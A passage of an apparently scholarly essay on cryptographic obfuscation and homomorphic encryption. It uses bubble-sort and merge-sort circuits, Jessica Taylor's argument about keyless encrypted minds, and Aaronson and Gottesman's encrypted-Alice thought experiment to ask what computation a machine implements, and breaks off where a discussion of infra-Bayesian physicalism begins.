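Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing but its outputs, as if it were running on a locked server. *Black-box obfuscation* is the formal definition of this ideal. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger and slower. If an efficient attacker can answer a yes-or-no question about the program from its code, another efficient attacker must be able to answer it about as well just by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs.

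In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof relies on the fact that we can feed a program's code to another program, which we can't do with a locked server. Choose two long random strings, α and β, and write two programs:

- C returns β if its input is α, and a row of zeros otherwise.
- D takes the code of another program, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 if it isn't.

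An attacker with obfuscated copies of both can run D on the code of C. Obfuscation doesn't change what the programs do, so D returns 1. If someone had replaced C with a dud that always returns zeros, D would almost certainly return 0. The attacker can therefore tell C from the dud. Someone who can only query the two programs can't, because they would have to guess α, or guess a program that turns α into β. To get the result for a single program, Barak and colleagues join C and D into one program with a switch, and the attacker runs one half on the other. (Circuits need a more elaborate version, because a circuit accepts inputs of only a fixed length and the obfuscated code may be too long.)

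They also construct programs that are even harder to protect. An efficient procedure can recover the original source code from *any* program that computes the same function, while black-box access reveals essentially nothing about certain bits of that code. The procedure can't show which algorithm an obfuscated program is running, because it returns the same source code for every equivalent program, whether that program follows the original steps or gets the same outputs in some other way.

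### A weaker guarantee

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. The definition doesn't specify what, if anything, this hides about a given circuit.

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gives a partial answer. If the obfuscator is efficient, anything an attacker can efficiently learn from the obfuscated program could also be efficiently learned from any other circuit that computes the same function and is the original program's size. This is because the attacker could obfuscate that other circuit, and nobody could efficiently distinguish the result from the obfuscated program.

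In *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) proposed a way to obfuscate all polynomial-size circuits in this sense, but its security depended on a new assumption. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai found a construction based on well-studied assumptions. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that quantum computers could break one of these. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main question in the field is whether a quantum-proof version exists. All lattice-based candidates rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which cryptographers have broken.

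Obfuscation also takes too much computation to be practical. Buterin (2026) writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and that Diamond iO, though much faster, is still infeasible. The cases below are therefore thought experiments for now.

### Two ways to sort eight numbers

Bubble sort and merge sort can each be built as a circuit that sorts eight numbers. Both circuits consist of *comparators*, identical small circuits that take two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The bubble-sort circuit compares the first number with the second, then the second with the third, and so on, which carries the largest number to last place. It then repeats this for the first seven places, then the first six, and so on, using 28 comparators in all. The merge-sort circuit sorts the first four numbers and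 the last four separately, then merges the two halves. A standard design needs 19 comparators. We can make the circuits the same size by adding nine comparators to the end of the merge-sort circuit, where they swap nothing because the numbers are already sorted.

Without obfuscation, the two circuits are easy to tell apart. Suppose the largest number starts in first place. In the bubble-sort circuit, it reaches last place after seven comparators. In the merge-sort circuit, it has only reached fourth place after the ten comparators that sort the two halves.

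Once both circuits are obfuscated, no efficient test can determine, noticeably more often than chance, whether an obfuscated sorter implements bubble sort or merge sort. Such a test would distinguish the obfuscated versions of two equally large circuits that compute the same function, which by definition no efficient procedure can do. This also rules out tests that run the program on chosen inputs, record the value on every wire, or change some values partway through, because anyone with the code can do all of this efficiently.

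Garg and colleagues reason in a similar way about a commercial problem. A company wants to release a demo of its software with some features missing. Removing their code is slow and may introduce bugs, but locking them only at the interface leaves the code in the program, where someone could find it. If the company locks the features and then obfuscates the program, nobody can efficiently tell the result from an obfuscated version that "has its smarts removed at the start".

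The sorting argument goes further than the FHE cases, where the owner of the key can check which algorithm is running. If we can check a criterion of implementation efficiently from the obfuscated program, we can't reliably use it to show that one sorter implements bubble sort and the other merge sort. Under such a criterion, each sorter might count as implementing both algorithms, or neither.

### A fact that no efficient test can find

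We could accept this and still hold that the two obfuscated programs implement different algorithms. Encryption gives this view some support, since a public key normally determines what the ciphertexts mean, even though nobody can feasibly work out their meaning from it. Perhaps the code of an obfuscated sorter also determines which algorithm it runs, and someone with unlimited time could find out.

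Goldwasser and Rothblum prove a theorem that seems to help. It concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP and continues with apparently harder and harder problems. Most researchers believe the hierarchy has infinitely many distinct levels. They show that it would stop at its second level if an efficient obfuscator could hide the difference between equivalent circuits even from observers with unlimited time. This holds even if the obfuscator works only on a very simple class of logical formulas.

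The idea is easiest to see with a perfect obfuscator, which turns equivalent formulas into exactly the same programs with the same probabilities. One could then prove that a formula has no solution by giving random choices for which the obfuscator turns it and an obviously unsolvable formula of the same size into the same program. Anyone can check this quickly. The proof is valid because a formula with a solution computes a different function and could never give the same program. Every unsolvable formula would therefore have a short proof that it is unsolvable, which most researchers think is false.

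So if the hierarchy doesn't collapse, any efficient obfuscator for all circuits must leave traces that would let an observer with unlimited computing power tell some equivalent circuits apart. But the theorem doesn't imply that our two sorters are such a pair, since an obfuscator could recognise them and output the merge sorter for both. A slow obfuscator can hide every such difference perfectly by finding the smallest circuits that compute the required function and outputting the first in alphabetical order. It turns both sorters into the same circuit, which may sort by neither method.

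### Only the function

This suggests another reply, which is that an obfuscated sorter implements the sorting function but no particular sorting algorithm. An obfuscator has to preserve only the function, and some obfuscators preserve nothing else.

The lookup table that answers every possible sequence of stimuli is an extreme example. Suppose we limit the length of the sequences and add idle gates to a brain emulation until it is as large as the table of its responses. No efficient algorithm could then tell obfuscated versions of the two apart, even though an efficient algorithm for programs of this size has time to read the whole table. An obfuscator that can produce programs this large can calculate every response and output the table in both cases. The resulting program would then only look up answers, even if the original was the emulation.

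The reply is too strong as a general claim, though. An obfuscated sorter still consists of gates that compute intermediate values, so it implements at least the circuit those gates form. Whether it also implements the original algorithm depends on how the obfuscator works, which the definition doesn't specify.

### Where the program came from

We might instead look at the program's history and say that a sorter implements merge sort if someone produced it by obfuscating a merge-sort circuit. History can be good evidence. If Alice keeps her original circuit and the random bits the obfuscator used, she can run the obfuscator again and show that it produces exactly the program Bob has.

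But the program's history can't make it an implementation of merge sort. The slow obfuscator produces the same circuit from both sorters, so if history determined which algorithm a machine implements, two identical machines would implement different algorithms just because their circuits came from different programs.

*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes a method called *local mixing* that makes the problem clearer. Its central step adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that compute the same function. No single replacement seems enough to change which algorithm the circuit implements. Yet in principle, a long enough series of replacements can turn any circuit into any equivalent one. For example, it could turn a bubble sorter into an ordinary, readable merge sorter, which would plainly implement merge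 sort even though it started as bubble sort.

### Two encrypted circuits in one program

The construction by Garg and colleagues does keep the original circuit, in encrypted form. It works like this:

1. The owner generates two pairs of FHE keys and encrypts a description of the circuit twice, once under each public key.
2. The owner writes a short decryption program that contains the first secret key, and obfuscates it with a simpler method that works only on shallow circuits. The owner then publishes this program, the public keys and the two ciphertexts.
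3. The user chooses an input and runs a universal circuit homomorphically on each ciphertext. This gives two encrypted answers. The user also keeps a record of the intermediate values.
4. The decryption program checks the record. If every step is correct, it decrypts the first answer. Otherwise it outputs 0.

Without the check, a user could get the program to decrypt the hidden circuit itself.

If the owner obfuscates the merge sorter in this way, both ciphertexts encrypt merge sort, and the machine runs it twice on each input. Garg and colleagues use an FHE scheme that always decrypts correctly, so neither ciphertext could also encrypt bubble sort. So for this obfuscator, there is a fact about which circuit is inside, although no efficient test can determine which.

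To prove that their method is secure, they change an obfuscated version of one circuit into an obfuscated version of the other in four steps, none of which anyone can efficiently detect. For our two sorters, the stages are:

| Stage | Circuit under the first key | Circuit under the second key | Answer the program decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bubble sort | Bubble sort | First |
| 1 | Bubble sort | Merge sort | First |
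| 2 | Bubble sort | Merge sort | Second |
| 3 | Merge sort | Merge sort | Second |
| 4 | Merge sort | Merge sort | First |

Two of the steps replace a ciphertext. In each, the decryption program contains only the key for the other ciphertext, so ordinary FHE security hides the change. The other two steps change which answer the program decrypts. Both sorters always give the same answer, so the program's output stays the same and the simpler obfuscator hides which key is inside.

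At stages 1 and 2, a single program holds both sorters, and the machine runs both on every input. Each secret key gives a readout map, so on the simple mapping account the machine implements both. Limits on how hard the map can be to apply, describe or find don't favour either sorter. Both maps are quick to apply and take one key to describe, and if anyone could feasibly find either key, the obfuscation would not be secure. Wegloop and Vach's ambiguous run also contained two computations, but they shared the same ciphertexts. Here the two computations use separate ciphertexts, and it seems natural to say the machine is running two programs.

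Suppose someone intervenes partway through the bubble sort by replacing an encrypted bit with an encryption of the opposite bit. The later ciphertexts change as they should, but the record no longer passes the check, so the program outputs 0. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, the homomorphic part of the run would therefore count as an implementation of bubble sort, but the program as a whole would not, because its final output doesn't change in the way bubble sort's would. Excluding the whole program is probably too strict, since a computer that shuts down when it detects a memory error is still running its programs until then.

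A criterion could also count only the sorter that supplies the answer. The machine would then implement bubble sort at stage 1 and merge sort at stage 2, even if the ciphertexts were the same at both stages. The only difference would be the secret key inside the obfuscated decryption program. This is a real difference in how the machine produces its output, but anyone who adopts the criterion has to accept that no efficient test can detect this difference.

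### Could an obfuscated person choose to come out?

Like Gottesman's Alice, a person running under FHE can't get a readable message out. In the comments on Aaronson's 2022 blog post, a reader called Psy-Kosh asked whether a modified scheme might let a mind running inside it choose to become readable.

Aaronson replied that this sounded more like obfuscation, because some of the outputs would have to be unencrypted. He mentioned the impossibility theorem, and Psy-Kosh asked whether it would still apply if the program revealed everything about itself as soon as it revealed anything.

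Aaronson thought the proof that black-box obfuscation is impossible in general would also apply to a program that simulates a person. Let *f*(*x*) be what the person says when given the input *x*. If *f*(*x*) begins with "LET ME OUT!", the program should output the complete, readable history of the computation. Otherwise it should output random garbage. Black-box obfuscation of this program would ensure that nobody learns anything unless the person asks to come out. But if the person can do anything like universal computation on *x* before deciding whether to ask, Aaronson argued, it should be possible to build the impossibility proof into the inputs for which the person asks. Perfect security would then be possible only in special cases.

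He gave only a sketch, but the programs C and D suggest how the details might go. Suppose the person has memorised α and β, and asks to come out only if *x* is α or the code of a program that outputs something containing β when given α. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs, will almost certainly never find either kind of *x*. Someone who has the obfuscated program can give the person a copy of its code. When the person runs that copy on α, the copy outputs a readable history that contains β, so the person asks to come out.

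This rules out a method that works for every possible person, but not necessarily one that works for a particular person. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether black-box obfuscation is possible for some useful class of programs.

Indistinguishability obfuscation could still be available for everyone. But suppose a person would never ask to come out, whatever input they received, and the program returns zeros instead of random garbage when the person doesn't ask. The program then returns zeros for every input, and so does a circuit of the same size with no person in it. After both are obfuscated, no efficient test can tell which one contained the person.

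## Does it matter where the key is, and what follows if it does not?

A machine computing under FHE performs the same operations wherever its secret key is, and whether or not the key still exists. In October 2025 Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argued from this that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no copy of its key exists. She went on to conclude that there is probably more to reality than physics. Some steps of her argument concern minds in particular, while others apply equally to other encrypted programs, such as a spam filter.

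### What the argument assumes

Taylor makes six assumptions before any key moves.

| Assumption | Her reason | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics has an ideal final form, covering everything anyone could in principle find out from inside the universe | Physics aims at such a theory | People who doubt that even an ideal physics is possible |
| Minds have states, including beliefs | People believe things, for instance that there is a wall behind them | Eliminativists, who deny that mental states exist |
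| A complete state of reality settles both the physical and the mental state of the universe | Physics and mind are both aspects of reality, which may also include things physics can't detect, such as a computer simulating our universe | People who doubt that one reality underlies both |
| Exactly one mental state goes with each possible physical state (supervenience) | Otherwise it would make no sense to ask which mental state goes with a physical dog | Dualists who think a separate mind acts on the body, and people who think philosophical zombies could exist in our universe |
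| A digital computer could be conscious | Three reasons, given below | People who think only living tissue can be conscious, or that brains do things no computer can |
| FHE can be secure against any computer that physics allows | Cryptographers generally believe that some schemes resist quantum computers | People who think physics has enough computing power to break every scheme |

Taylor gives three reasons for thinking that a digital computer could be conscious. First, if no program could reproduce a mind's behaviour, some physical process would have to do something that no computer can, which she doubts. Second, she relies on Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), in which a brain is replaced piece by piece with a simulation that behaves the same way. If the result were not conscious, experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish without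 any change in the person's behaviour, and neither seems plausible. Third, someone who knew that no digital computer is conscious would also know that our universe is not a computer simulation, and Taylor finds it presumptuous to conclude that from the philosophy of mind.

This last reason seems weak. Anyone who knows that thermostats have no experiences can infer that they are not a thermostat, and nobody finds that presumptuous. But many experts share her conclusion. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median estimate was 90%, and the most common was 100%.

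The assumption about encryption requires only one secure scheme, and FHE based on unstructured learning with errors (LWE) is still a candidate.

### From the next desk to nowhere

Suppose first that the key is at hand. Taylor compares this case to a virtual machine. Anyone who thinks a digital computer can be conscious has to allow some layers between the program and the hardware, so she asks why encryption should be different.

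Taylor imagines a corporation that employs brain emulations, runs them encrypted, and decrypts their work. If encryption prevented consciousness, the corporation would get all the work, perhaps including papers about consciousness, without anyone experiencing it. Taylor thinks this would break the principle that you "can't get something from nothing". Anyone who disagrees would have to hold that a mind can survive the move from neurons to chips but not encryption with the key right there. She calls this position "picky quasi-functionalism". Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of.

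The fading qualia argument, with some adjustment, can also support this step. In the comments on Aaronson's 2022 blog post, a reader called Zeb said that replacing neurons one at a time makes uploading seem survivable, but that encrypting them one at a time would not work, because an encrypted neuron couldn't communicate with its unencrypted neighbours. Aaronson suggested keeping the key until every neuron is encrypted and then throwing it away. Until then, a device at the border could decrypt signals leaving the encrypted part and encrypt signals entering it. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, so the argument applies as before. It covers encryption while the key is available, but doesn't settle what happens once the key is thrown away.

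Taylor next moves the key one centimetre further away, which surely makes no difference to the mind. Repeating this nearly a billion billion times takes the key a light year away, where someone could still in principle retrieve it. Anyone who denies that the mind is unaffected would have to say either that consciousness disappears at some particular centimetre, and presumably returns if the key moves back, or that it gradually fades with distance.

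Arguments from many small steps can go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Taylor replies that a gradual fading of consciousness would have no effect on behaviour. She also has a more direct argument. Suppose the machine runs to the end while the key is far away, and someone then brings the key back and decrypts the results. If the distance had prevented consciousness, we would again have got something from nothing. Besides, the machine never uses the readable key, so moving the key doesn't change any state the machine goes through.

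Finally, someone destroys the key while it is a light year from the machine, so no effect can reach the machine for a year. If destroying the key immediately changed the encrypted mind's behaviour, it would send a signal faster than light. If the mind lost its experiences but behaved the same, it would become something like a philosophical zombie. Taylor adds a case in which someone later guesses the key. It would be odd if consciousness stopped when the key was destroyed and started again when someone guessed it. Guessing a key takes a lot of computation, but that computation has nothing in common with what a brain computes, so it is unlikely to be the source of the experience.

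One can still reject this step by saying that which minds exist depends on the state of the whole universe, not just on the state of the machine and its surroundings. Some facts do depend on distant events. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, even if he is a light year away and nothing in her changes. Taylor's argument therefore requires that being conscious is unlike being a widow in this respect. That is easy to believe, since whether I am in pain now hardly seems to depend on what just happened to a distant hard drive. But this is an intuition about minds, and it may not apply to everything a machine can be said to do.

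### The same steps for a spam filter

If we replace the brain emulation with a spam filter, we no longer need to assume that digital computers can be conscious. We also can no longer appeal to zombies, since nobody thinks filtering email involves an inner experience that could be missing.

The principle that we can't get something from nothing becomes firmer. If the owner decrypts a full record of the filter's intermediate values, something must have computed them. Decryption involves too little computation to have produced them, so the machine did. The principle has to apply to the whole record, because correct answers alone would show only that the computing happened somewhere at some time. For example, a lookup table gives correct answers, but whoever filled it in did the computing in advance.

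Losing the key changes only how long it takes to find the readout map. So on any criterion that ignores this time, the system still implements the filter after the key is destroyed. This argument doesn't require moving the key, even by centimetres, or relying on intuitions about distant events.

The result is different if we limit the time allowed to find the map. Fetching a key from a light year away takes at least two years, so the key's distance matters somewhat, and destroying the key matters far more.

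Someone could consistently adopt this limit and treat "runs a spam filter" as a relational fact, like being a widow. This would seem natural to anyone who agrees with Schweizer that implementation is something observers ascribe. But anyone who adopts the limit would have to specify who must be able to find the map, since the answer may differ between the owner and an inspector, and accept that a machine can stop running a filter without itself changing.

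### What an outside observer could not work out

Suppose Taylor is right that the encrypted mind is conscious without a key. Imagine an observer who knows the complete physical state of the universe at this moment and can do any calculation that physics allows in polynomial time. If the encryption is secure, even this observer can't work out what the mind is thinking. The mind itself knows what it is experiencing, and it might also know the decryption key or the solution to a puzzle that nobody outside can solve. In Taylor's terms, mind exceeds physics "epistemically", meaning in what it knows.

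Nobody can feasibly read the mind's thoughts from outside, but this doesn't mean the mind has solved a problem too hard for physics. Encryption doesn't let the hidden program solve a hard puzzle in fewer steps than it would need unencrypted. The mind can know the solution only if someone supplied it or the program has run long enough to find it.

An observer who also knew the past could look up the moment when the owner generated the key. Taylor replies that easy access to past states would require a record of them, which would be information beyond the present physical state. She also thinks a mind can access the distant past only through its traces in the present and the recent past, so its present experience shouldn't depend directly on how someone once made a key. In principle, the encrypted starting state could have come about by chance, without any key, although this is extraordinarily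 unlikely.

One commenter objected that the laws of quantum physics are reversible, so the information in a destroyed key still exists somewhere. Taylor replied that it could spread out as heat or fall into a black hole, where nobody could retrieve it.

If the mind depends only on what is physically nearby, the machine's state must determine what the mind is experiencing. During a long computation, it normally does, because the machine stores the evaluation key, but a few ciphertexts by themselves might fit more than one secret key.

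Another commenter asked what would happen if two keys gave two different minds. Taylor thought that almost all short keys would decrypt the data to noise, and that a reading with no representation of a world wouldn't count as a mind. She didn't know whether anyone could deliberately encrypt two minds at once. Wegloop and Vach's run with the keys 3 and 5 suggests someone could, at least with an insecure scheme. Encrypting two minds at once would be compatible with supervenience as Taylor defines it, because she allows one physical state to correspond to a collection of minds.

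### Three options

Taylor states the problem with three functions. Let *R* be the set of possible states of reality, *P* the set of physical states and *M* the set of mental states. One function, *f*, takes each state of reality to its physical state, and another, *g*, takes it to its mental state. Supervenience means that there is also a function *h* that takes physical states to mental states, so that for every state of reality *r*,

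*h*(*f*(*r*)) = *g*(*r*).

If there can be conscious encrypted minds without keys, no computer that physics allows can calculate *h* in polynomial time. That leaves open how hard it is to calculate *g*, which starts from the whole of reality. Taylor distinguishes three possibilities:

- *Mind exceeds reality.* Nothing can calculate *g* efficiently, even with all the computing power that reality has.
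- *Reality computes more than physics.* Reality has enough computing power to calculate *g* efficiently, but physics does not.
- *Reality holds more information than physics.* A computer that obeys our physics could calculate *g* efficiently if it had the full state of reality to start from.

Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive. Suppose you learned that you were inside an encrypted computation. You would seem to see real objects, but nobody could feasibly work out how they look to you, even from a complete description of everything real. She says it is as if some extra computation were producing your experience, with nowhere in reality for it to take place.

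Taylor illustrates the second option with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Creatures in such a grid might encrypt their messages with RSA and be unable to break it. We could simulate their world and use a large enough quantum computer to break the encryption. Perhaps whatever underlies our physics likewise has more computing power than we do. She thinks this option has the fewest conceptual problems, but wonders why we would then find ourselves in a universe with only quantum computing power. She also notes that FHE might be possible at the deeper level too, in which case a mind encrypted there would raise the same puzzle.

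The third option is that reality records some high-level facts directly, alongside the microscopic ones. Taylor offers a loose comparison with HashLife, a program that speeds up the Game of Life by storing what happens to large patterns, while giving exactly the same results as the cell-by-cell rules. Reality might similarly record the hidden thoughts of an encrypted mind. Given supervenience, the physical state already fixes those thoughts, so recording them would only make them feasible to work out.

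Taylor's main hypothesis is that the second or third option is true, so she rejects strict physicalism, the view that physics is all there is. But the first option, despite its alarming name, "mind exceeds reality", is compatible with strict physicalism. If reality is physics, then *g* and *h* are the same function, which is infeasible to calculate. A physicalist can therefore accept everything up to this point and say that some real facts are too hard to work out from the others.

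### Does a fixed fact have to be a computable one?

Commenting on jessicata's post, J Bostock called the first option the most intuitive of the three. Bostock saw no reason why something that knew a brain's physical state should be able to work out its contents efficiently.

Bostock also suspected that reading an encrypted mind might be easier than it seems. Encryption only maps one set of states to another, so an observer who can build a causal model of an ordinary brain might be able to build the same model of an encrypted one. The hard part in either case would be finding the right abstractions. Taylor replied that encryption makes this search infeasible.

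Another commenter explained that in an ordinary case, an observer could search by watching the brain's sensory inputs and motor outputs and noticing when it returned to a similar state. Under FHE, all of this looks like random bits, and even the toy two-bit machine hid its cycle from anyone without the key.

In a different objection, a commenter argues that Taylor treats a limit on what observers can work out as if it were a gap in what physics determines. The physical state of the air and the light fixes how a rainbow looks to someone, for example, but even an observer with a quantum computer might not be able to work out the exact appearance efficiently. If this showed that something exceeds physics, the rainbow's appearance would exceed physics, and so would weather, living things and economies.

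Taylor doubted that a rainbow is hard in the relevant way, because although there may be a lot to calculate, nothing in it resembles a code. She made similar points about a cell-by-cell scan of a small animal and about turbulence, where the large-scale flow at a given moment is easy to determine from the positions of the particles, even though its future is hard to predict. If a rainbow's appearance proved infeasible to work out, she would apply the same three options to it. She considers appearances mental, so to say that they exceed physics is to say that mind does.

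Her reply seems right about the rainbow, but other examples avoid the problem. Suppose someone multiplies two large secret primes, writes the product on a piece of paper and destroys every record of the primes. The product determines the primes, but as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can't feasibly find them. If the number were instead constructed from a quantum-resistant problem, a quantum computer couldn't feasibly recover the secret either. Nobody would conclude that the paper contains something beyond physics.

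Taylor accepts that high-level facts can be impossible to compute. Her example uses the number of atoms in a table to pick out a digit of a number that no program can compute. She thinks mental facts are different because a mind observes its own beliefs, which indicates that they are real. If experience is real, some process must produce it. When we see the result of a difficult computation, such as mining bitcoin, we assume the computation happened somewhere, so she thinks we should ask where it happened in this case.

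When an encrypted mind notices one of its own beliefs, the machine seems to carry out the noticing without special difficulty. The noticing is a step of the hidden program, and the machine performs it on ciphertexts like every other step. Translating the belief into a form an outsider could read would be infeasible, but the mind never needs this translation. One of Taylor's commenters similarly said that a brain has its own computing power, and that requiring more for its experiences to be real seems unnecessary.

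If that is right, the encrypted mind gives us no reason to prefer the second or third option to the first. It is a further principle that reality must contain the mind's experiences in a form that can be read off efficiently, and Taylor herself accepts that this principle can't hold for everything real. She applies it to experience by relying on the access that minds have to their own states, but the machine's ordinary steps already explain that access.

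Philosophers of physics have had a related dispute about *emergence*, the appearance of new properties in large systems. *Emergence* (2012) reports the complaint that some writers treat the practical difficulty of deriving a property as evidence that it is metaphysically new. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) imagines giving a microscopic theory to the most powerful finite supercomputer possible. If the computer failed to produce an intelligible description of the large-scale physics, we would presumably not conclude that the large-scale physics was something over and above the microscopic. Encryption makes the difficulty much greater, since the computing time grows faster than any polynomial as the key gets longer, but the same distinction between practical difficulty and metaphysical novelty applies.

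Adding to the basis from which we derive the mental facts also risks triviality. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) warns that a supervenience claim becomes trivially true if we make the underlying set of properties as large as we need to fix the others. Taylor's third option similarly enlarges the basis to make derivation efficient. If we may count any information that makes an encrypted mind easy to read as part of reality, every mind will be easy to read from reality, and we will have learned little about encryption.

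### Looking from inside the encryption

Ben Livengood suggested in the comments that an all-knowing observer could encrypt a copy of itself under the mind's public key, and the copy could then examine the mind's thoughts within the same encrypted computation. To see several minds with different keys, the observer would need one layer of encryption for each, and the innermost copy would see them all. The slowdown would multiply with each layer, so if each made the computation a thousand times slower, ten would make it 10³⁰ times slower.

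Taylor first thought that the observer would need the secret key, but Livengood pointed out that the public key is enough. Livengood later conceded that a machine may hold only an evaluation key, from which it might not be possible to derive a public key. This concession may have been unnecessary, because a circuit can have the observer's starting state built in as constants, and the evaluation key is enough to run such a circuit on the hidden data.

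The proposal leaves the original difficulty in place because the copy can't report back. The outside observer still can't work out the mind's thoughts, and we have only added another hidden mind that can. The proposal also assumes that encrypted observers are conscious, as Livengood acknowledged, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

It does show that what an observer can feasibly know depends on where the observer is. Another commenter drew this conclusion, saying that one can be omniscient from more than one direction, and that ours only looks simpler to us. Taylor replied that any perspective that took in both sides at once would be an example of her third option, because no one could feasibly derive it from the physical state.

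### Alice and the black hole

In the story Aaronson told three years earlier, Gottesman's Alice encrypts an emulation of herself to read the encrypted emails, and so carries out Livengood's proposal on herself. If encrypted minds are conscious and the emulation is still Alice, she learns in a reasonable time what the emails say.

She still has no feasible way to tell anyone outside. If someone restarts her from a copy of the original scan, she comes back without having read anything. The owner of the secret key could decrypt the later Alice, who would remember the emails, but the owner could read them anyway.

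Gottesman wanted to assess the *quantum extended Church–Turing thesis*, a claim about physics which holds that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate everything in nature. The physicist Leonard Susskind had described a case that seems to threaten it, in which Alice is given a quantum state that encodes a universe containing a black hole. Working out what is inside the black hole from this state appears to take exponential time, even on a quantum computer. But Alice can upload herself into a quantum computer that simulates this universe, jump into the simulated black hole and look. As with the emails, she can't get the answer out in a feasible time.

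Aaronson presents Gottesman's story as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it. (Gottesman didn't call it that.) The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose Alice's look inside the simulated black hole refutes the thesis, because she sees the answer to a problem that quantum computers can't solve efficiently.
2. By the same reasoning, reading the encrypted emails refutes it too, since decrypting them is also infeasible for a quantum computer.
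3. But the emails require only an ordinary computer running FHE, and a quantum computer can efficiently simulate anything an ordinary computer does.
4. So the email case can't refute the thesis, and neither can the black hole case.

Aaronson accepts the third step because the email case involves no new physical phenomenon. From outside, a computer is carrying out an ordinary computation. Whether anything more has happened depends on which physical systems count as Alice, and he leaves that question to the philosophy of mind.

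The analogy is imperfect because, as Aaronson later noticed, nothing in the black hole case corresponds to a decryption key, a short secret that would make the interior easy to read. The argument doesn't need one, because it requires only that getting in is easy and getting the answer out is hard.

Some readers objected that a simulated Mars rover would serve the story as well as a conscious Alice. Aaronson replied that with a rover, nobody would be tempted to say the thesis had failed, because all that matters is what people outside can measure. The temptation comes from imagining that *you* could go in and see the answer.

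Aaronson also concluded that the person who chose the problem has to see the solution. It isn't enough for just any observer to see it, because a quantum computer can create a superposition of every candidate solution to a puzzle, with a simulated agent who sees a solution only in the branches where the guess is correct. If that counted as solving the puzzle, a huge class of hard problems would become easy. His requirement raises the question of what counts as the same person.

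The physicist Matt Leifer asked what would happen if we encrypted every conscious being under the same key. They could all talk to the encrypted Alice and learn what the emails said, and nobody would be left outside for whom the answer was inaccessible. Gottesman replied that even this would not violate the thesis, because the hard problem is to *decrypt* information about the emails, and Alice has only *learned* it. These normally amount to the same thing, but not in this case.

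Other writers have restricted the thesis to results that people can share. *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020) concludes that the thesis is wrong as usually stated, because someone who falls into a black hole can quickly learn something that should take far too long to compute. The paper keeps the narrower prediction that nobody can efficiently send such a result back out. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) suggests that the thesis should apply only when two observers can separate, meet again and compare how efficiently each has computed. Susskind, commenting on Aaronson's post, agreed with Gottesman that the thesis holds when correctly formulated.

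Under a restriction of this kind, encrypted Alice is no exception to the thesis, since she can't bring her answer out to compare it with anyone else's. This also weakens the case for Taylor's second option. Taylor has Alice's knowledge of the emails in mind when she says that mind exceeds physics, but an ordinary computer can run the computation that gives Alice this knowledge, so we don't need a deeper level of reality with more computing power to explain it. All of this assumes that there is an Alice in the machine to read the emails, which Kosoy denies.

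## What does infra-Bayesian physicalism say about encrypted runs?

Kosoy's reason for denying that the encrypted Alice reads the emails comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. IBP is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The laws of physics describe particles and fields but not what any particular agent will see, so an agent that believes a physical theory still has to work out where it is in the world the theory describes. Kosoy explains how an IBP agent does this in an interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). The agent knows its own source code, and it searches its picture of the universe for places where that code is running. If the code is running on certain inputs, the agent should expect to see those inputs.

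For this, the agent needs a test for whether the universe runs a given program. Under IBP, the universe runs the program if the physical history would have been different had the program's output been different. This test starts from the program, whereas other criteria of implementation involve looking for a readout map.

Suppose a calculator works out 7 × 9. If the product were 42 instead of 63, the display would show 42, so the universe runs this computation. Putnam's rock would have gone through the same states whatever the automaton did, so it gives us no reason to think that the universe runs the automaton. An agent could adopt a contrived hypothesis that ties the rock's states to the automaton's, but Kosoy wants agents to start with a strong preference for simple hypotheses. This preference serves the same purpose as the limit that other accounts place on the readout map.

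The test depends only on outputs. If an agent knows that bubble sort and merge sort always give the same result, a machine that sorts a list by either method makes both programs count as running. To check for particular steps, we have to ask about other programs, such as one that outputs the list after ten comparisons of a bubble sort.

### Beliefs that leave the output open

An IBP hypothesis has three parts:

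- *Possible results of computations.* Each possibility assigns an output to every program the agent is considering. Only one of them is right about every program, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which.
- *Possible physical states.* A state here is a whole history of the universe, not its condition at one moment. Each hypothesis has its own set of states, so one might describe atoms and another might describe screens and keyboards.
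- *A joint belief about the two.* For example, the agent may believe that whatever number appears on a screen will be the output of a certain program.

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible output of a program a probability. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. If it has no idea whether a program will output 0 or 1, the set includes a distribution on which the output is certainly 0, another on which it is certainly 1, and every distribution in between.

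In IBP, asking whether the universe runs a program makes sense only for an agent that doesn't yet know the program's output. An agent that is already sure that 2 + 2 is 4 doesn't consider any history in which the answer is 5, so it has nothing to compare the actual history with. The formal definition then counts 2 + 2 as running in every universe. An agent that knew the output of every program would have to conclude that the universe runs them all.

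### The bridge transform

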